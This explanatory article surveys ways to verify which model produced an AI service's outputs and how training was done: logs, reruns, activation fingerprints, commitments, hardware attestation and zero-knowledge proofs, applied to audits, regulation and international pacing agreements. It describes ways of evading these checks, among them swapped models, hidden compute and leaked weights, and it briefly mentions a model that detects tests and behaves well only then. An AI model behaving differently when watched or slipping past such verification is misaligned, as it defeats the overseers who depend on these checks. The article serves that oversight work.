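Today a company can usually give an auditor only a log, which costs next to nothing to keep. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, can record the input and output of each request, though noze notes that the feature is off by default. Such a log shows that someone called the model but not which weights produced the output, and the auditor has to trust whoever keeps it.

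An auditor who has the weights can rerun a sample of requests. Rerunning 1% of them adds about 1% to the computing bill, while proving those same requests would nearly double the bill for short answers and add about 14% in the long-reply example above. But the provider has to trust the auditor not to leak the weights, and the public has to trust the auditor's result, whereas anyone can check a zkSNARK.

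Replies also do not repeat exactly, so a mismatch is weak evidence of cheating. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services and open-source programs on a user's own hardware both give varying answers to the same question, even with greedy decoding. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same model, prompt and software produce different outputs on different GPUs.

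Activation fingerprints avoid this problem by comparing activations, the intermediate values a model computes on its way to each token, instead of words. In TOPLOC, a method from the start-up Prime Intellect, the provider sends a compact record of the largest activations along with the reply. A checker runs the finished text through the same model in one pass and accepts small differences from the record. The provider does almost no extra work, but the checker needs a GPU and a copy of the weights, so the method suits open models best.

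The tolerance for differences in activations has to allow for different chips but still catch a compressed copy of the model, and no theorem gives the right setting. Matching activations show only that the provider ran the right model over the text, and a cheaper model could have written that text first. The checker should therefore also test whether the right model would have been likely to choose those tokens.

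Other methods have the provider commit to its intermediate values without proving every step. One of these, TensorCommitments, adds 0.97% to the provider's computing time. Anchuri and colleagues use a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list of values into one hash, so the provider can later reveal any entry but cannot change it. The verifier picks random paths through the network, and the provider reveals the entries along them. On Llama-2-7B and a small image classifier, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The method should work well for detecting a swapped model, because a different model changes nearly every value. A provider that altered only a few values would have a fair chance of escaping detection, which a sound zkSNARK would not allow.

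*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead runs the model under secure multi-party computation, in which several machines work on data that none of them can read alone. One of its protocols is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass of Llama-2-7B. Its guarantees are weaker, and multi-party computation generally relies on the machines not colluding.

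Hardware attestation is the strongest competitor, since companies already use it. A secure chip hashes the software as it starts up and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer controls. If the software also hashes the weights when it loads them, a customer can use the signature to check which model is running. The model runs at close to its normal speed, in floating point, with random sampling and a context of any length, none of which is possible with FlashProve yet.

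Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its working credentials only after checking such a measurement. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched a similar design, in which a key server releases its keys only to machines whose measurements match. Neither design alone lets an outsider confirm which model produced a reply, but the same signatures could be used for that.

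The customer then has to trust the chip, its maker and the software the chip has measured. noze notes that Nvidia's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its protection. That exclusion is reasonable when a customer renting a server fears other tenants, but it matters much more when the provider is the suspect, because the provider, or a data centre working for it, has physical access to the chip. A provider could attest every reply and also prove a few at random, so that someone who broke into the chip to swap the model would still risk failing a proof.

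## Trials in auditing, regulation and international agreements

A failed proof has no consequences unless somebody knows what the committed model was supposed to do and can penalise the provider for running another one. Holding a provider to account takes four steps:

1. An auditor tests the model.
2. The auditor publishes the results with a commitment to the model's weights.
3. The provider proves later outputs against the same commitment.
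4. Someone with power over the provider, such as a regulator, a court or a large customer, acts when a proof fails or never arrives.

Cryptography supplies the commitment and the proofs, but institutions have to decide which tests matter, who may demand a proof, how long the provider must keep its records and what penalty it faces for a missing proof. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator currently can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

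### Tying test results to later outputs

South and colleagues built a working version of the technical steps in 2024 with EZKL, whose founder, Jason Morton, was a co-author. The provider runs its model on a public test set, makes a zkSNARK for each answer, and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the model's score. A customer who doubts an output can then challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. South and colleagues suggest that whoever loses the challenge might pay for the proof.

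The trial covered eight small models. Each proof took 0.3 seconds for a simple neural network with 3,610 parameters. For nanoGPT, a language model with 250,624 parameters, proving a single token took 46 minutes, so a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions would have taken 32 days on one machine. Speed is no longer the main obstacle, since FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second for a model with over a million times as many parameters as nanoGPT.

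A provider can also train on a public test set before committing to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by fixing the order of events. The auditor announces what it will measure, the provider commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. The auditor could measure the difference in error between two groups of people, how the model responds to toxic prompts, or the error on one particular text, since an unusually low error suggests that the model memorised it.

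For texts of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover only the main operations, not a complete audit. The auditor needs fresh texts for each new version of the model, because the developer has seen the old ones.

Later proofs must also belong to the right request. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) study reward models, which score other models' answers, in a hypothetical marketplace that pays workers according to those scores. They changed the service details attached to a generic proof of inference in six ways, and the proof stayed valid every time, so a provider could attach a genuine proof to the wrong job. Their system makes the verifier check the request, the model and the numerical settings together, and it rejected every swap they tried.

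Each score took 50 to 206 seconds for reward models with one to eight billion parameters. But the integer version agreed with the original about which of two answers was better only 93.5% to 99% of the time, so rounding could cost some workers money.

### Audits of the training data

Testing a model can't always show whether it was trained on a particular photographer's pictures, and the company that trained it may refuse to show its data to anyone. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica, Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system designed for such cases.

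The developer commits to its dataset, trains the model on the data in an order set by public random numbers, and proves that this training produced the committed weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or the weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

Training is harder to prove than inference partly because it changes each weight by tiny amounts. On a scale where 127 stands for 1, an adjustment of 0.003 rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. ZKAudit uses scales where as much as 32,768 stands for 1, and at that setting 0.003 becomes 98. The extra precision makes proving slower. One training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds to prove at a scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds at 32,768.

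Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on small image classifiers and a small film recommender. The classifiers lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. The audits themselves varied widely in cost:

| Audit | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recommender burying an item? (rank to within 5 percentage points) | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
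| Does the training set contain a copyrighted image? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the training inputs were different? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

The check for buried items compares the item with a random sample of others to estimate its rank. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true rank, with at most a probability $\delta$ of missing by more, the auditor needs a sample of

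$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $\delta$ is 10%, this gives the trial's sample sizes of 600 items for a margin of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of 1. Reducing the margin from 5 points to 1 raises the cost about 25-fold.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison understates the cost for such a company, because its recommender would be far larger than one trained on the ratings of 6,040 film viewers.

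The ZKAudit paper opens with the example of Twitter, which published its recommendation algorithm in 2023 but kept the weights secret. With ZKAudit, a user who suspected Twitter of suppressing a post could ask for proof of the post's rank. But the trial used film ratings, and a real audit would require Twitter to commit to its weights and answer the request.

ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect data manipulated to corrupt the model. Training may also start from a public model, and the proof doesn't cover that model's own training data, which might include the photographer's pictures.

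Proofs of training have advanced less than proofs of inference since then. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still describes training as substantially harder to prove. Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it avoids this difficulty by proving how well the finished model performs rather than how the developer made it.

### Evidence for regulators

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, requires evidence that high-risk AI systems meet standards of transparency, robustness and human oversight. It does not require zkML proofs, and no other law appears to require them or give them special weight as evidence. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, ZKMLOps, that would let companies produce such proofs as part of their compliance work.

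In one example, an imaginary bank has to show that its approved model produced its credit scores. The bank commits to the model and to an approved set of inputs, then proves that the model produced the score for one of those inputs. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model, and weighs the proof with other evidence before issuing a certificate.

A credit model with 7,800 parameters took 0.7 seconds to prove on an Apple workstation. Image models with 415,000 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds, which Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute to the software padding every circuit to the same size. This is surprising because the largest model does 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest, and South and colleagues found that the same software's proving time grew roughly in line with the arithmetic. The 7.8 seconds is therefore an unreliable basis for estimating how long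 larger audits would take.

The bank could also give the auditor proofs of the approved model's scores while using a different model on real applicants. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and suggest closing it with hardware attestation or a tamper-evident record of every score. The challenges South and colleagues proposed would also help, because the bank would have to prove the score it actually gave an applicant. Applicants would need a legal right to make these challenges.

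Scaramuzza and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. Proofs against a single commitment would stop a company from swapping models after a test, but not from using a model that detects the test and behaves well only then, which is closer to what Volkswagen did.

### Prototypes and products

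These trials were research experiments, and Scaramuzza and colleagues leave tests with real companies to future work. Without a legal requirement, adoption depends on what providers gain from it. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers have their own reason to want verifiable inference, because it can expose insiders who tamper with a model. Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype. FlashProve is one, but it proves the replies of a Meta model and is not a service for Claude's customers.

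Attestable's launch in August 2026 consisted of funding and early test results. According to noze, the company said its 16K-token limit and its rounding of matrix multiplications to integers were temporary.

Lagrange has advertised a total of 12 million proofs, but that figure does not show how many were test runs on toy networks, or how many, if any, concerned disputed medical decisions or were checked and relied on by a customer. A named customer that withheld a payment or reversed a decision because a proof failed would be much better evidence of accountability.

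### What inference proofs could add to an agreement

Proofs might also help rival companies or countries check each other's compliance with an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He proposes legislation that would include audits, independent evaluators inside AI companies and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could be one tool for verifying compliance with such pacing requirements.

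A pacing rule might limit the share of its computing that a company uses to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which this share falls from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. The company would log every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

An inference proof could confirm that a logged job was a reply from the declared model, but not what the reply was for. A company's own coding agents may speed up its research using the same model that customers use to write emails, and the proofs for both uses would look the same.

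Inference proofs also cannot reveal undeclared computing. A proof shows that one computation gave a certain result, but it does not rule out other computations. If a laboratory has 100,000 chips, declares 60,000 of them and proves every reply they produce, all the proofs will pass even while the other 40,000 chips train a secret model. Dean and Larsen count the use of outside computers among the loopholes that worry them most.

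Some researchers want agreements to begin with inference-only verification, which means checking that the monitored chips only run permitted models and don't train new ones. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) supports work on this but warns against relying mostly on it. Lui defines it to include measures to account for undeclared computation, alongside proofs or re-run samples.

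None of this is ready for use in a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better verification, the data centres could be turned back on.

### Proving a frontier training run

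An agreement could instead allow training up to a limit. The AI Act already uses a threshold of about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to identify models that might pose systemic risks, but it relies on developers to report their own totals. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check them:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the data, the starting weights and the architecture.
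2. During training, the developer's chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. Devices that the auditor owns or trusts also hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps to check at random. The developer re-runs each one from stored weights and proves that the results match the hashes.

Without the record of network traffic, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. The proof also checks the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, so the developer doesn't have to train an integer version of its model.

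Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that pays for making the chips give exactly the same results each time, and none of it covers generating the proofs. They extrapolated the estimate from tests on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight GPUs. At larger scale, one common way of splitting a model across chips would lose 64% to 89% of its communication speed unless someone writes new software for it.

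They expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as the one FlashProve proves. Even a finished system would show only that the declared run stayed under the limit, and the developer could still train another model elsewhere.

### Re-running samples instead

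Inspectors could also check a sample of a rival's computations by rerunning them, but the two sides would have to agree on whose computer to use. Using the inspectors' computer would require the developer to load its secret weights and its customers' prompts onto a rival's machine, while using the developer's would require the inspectors to trust its output.

Hardware attestation would require both sides to trust the chipmaker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make suitable hardware, and they estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to deploy. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspectors can check the result on their own computer without receiving the weights. The case for zkML is stronger here than in most commercial disputes, where the parties can usually find an auditor they both trust.

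The proofs have to be zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) presents a system whose main proof reveals some information about the computation, so it is suitable only for models with public weights. About 20,000 such proofs from a closed model would leak its weights. Inspectors who checked 60 replies a day would reach that number in 11 months.

Proving only a sample of requests would reduce the computing needed for zero-knowledge proofs. At FlashProve's higher overhead of 94 times, a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove about one request in 94,000. A laboratory could then fake about 94,000 records, on average, before a check caught one. That might be acceptable if each request was too small to hide much training.

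*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tentatively prefers re-running samples of a data centre's AI computations to proving them with zkML. Re-running a sample takes much less computation than proving it, and it works with models and context lengths that no zkML system can handle yet. Devices on the network would record the data centre's traffic, and inspectors would examine random samples on machines with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are the alternative if they mature enough to become the better choice.

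Isolating the machines would protect a model's weights better than its design. If 1,000 bits a second leaked out, copying a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, but a short description of a new training method could leak in a minute. Many current zkML systems would not protect the design either, because they make the model's architecture public.
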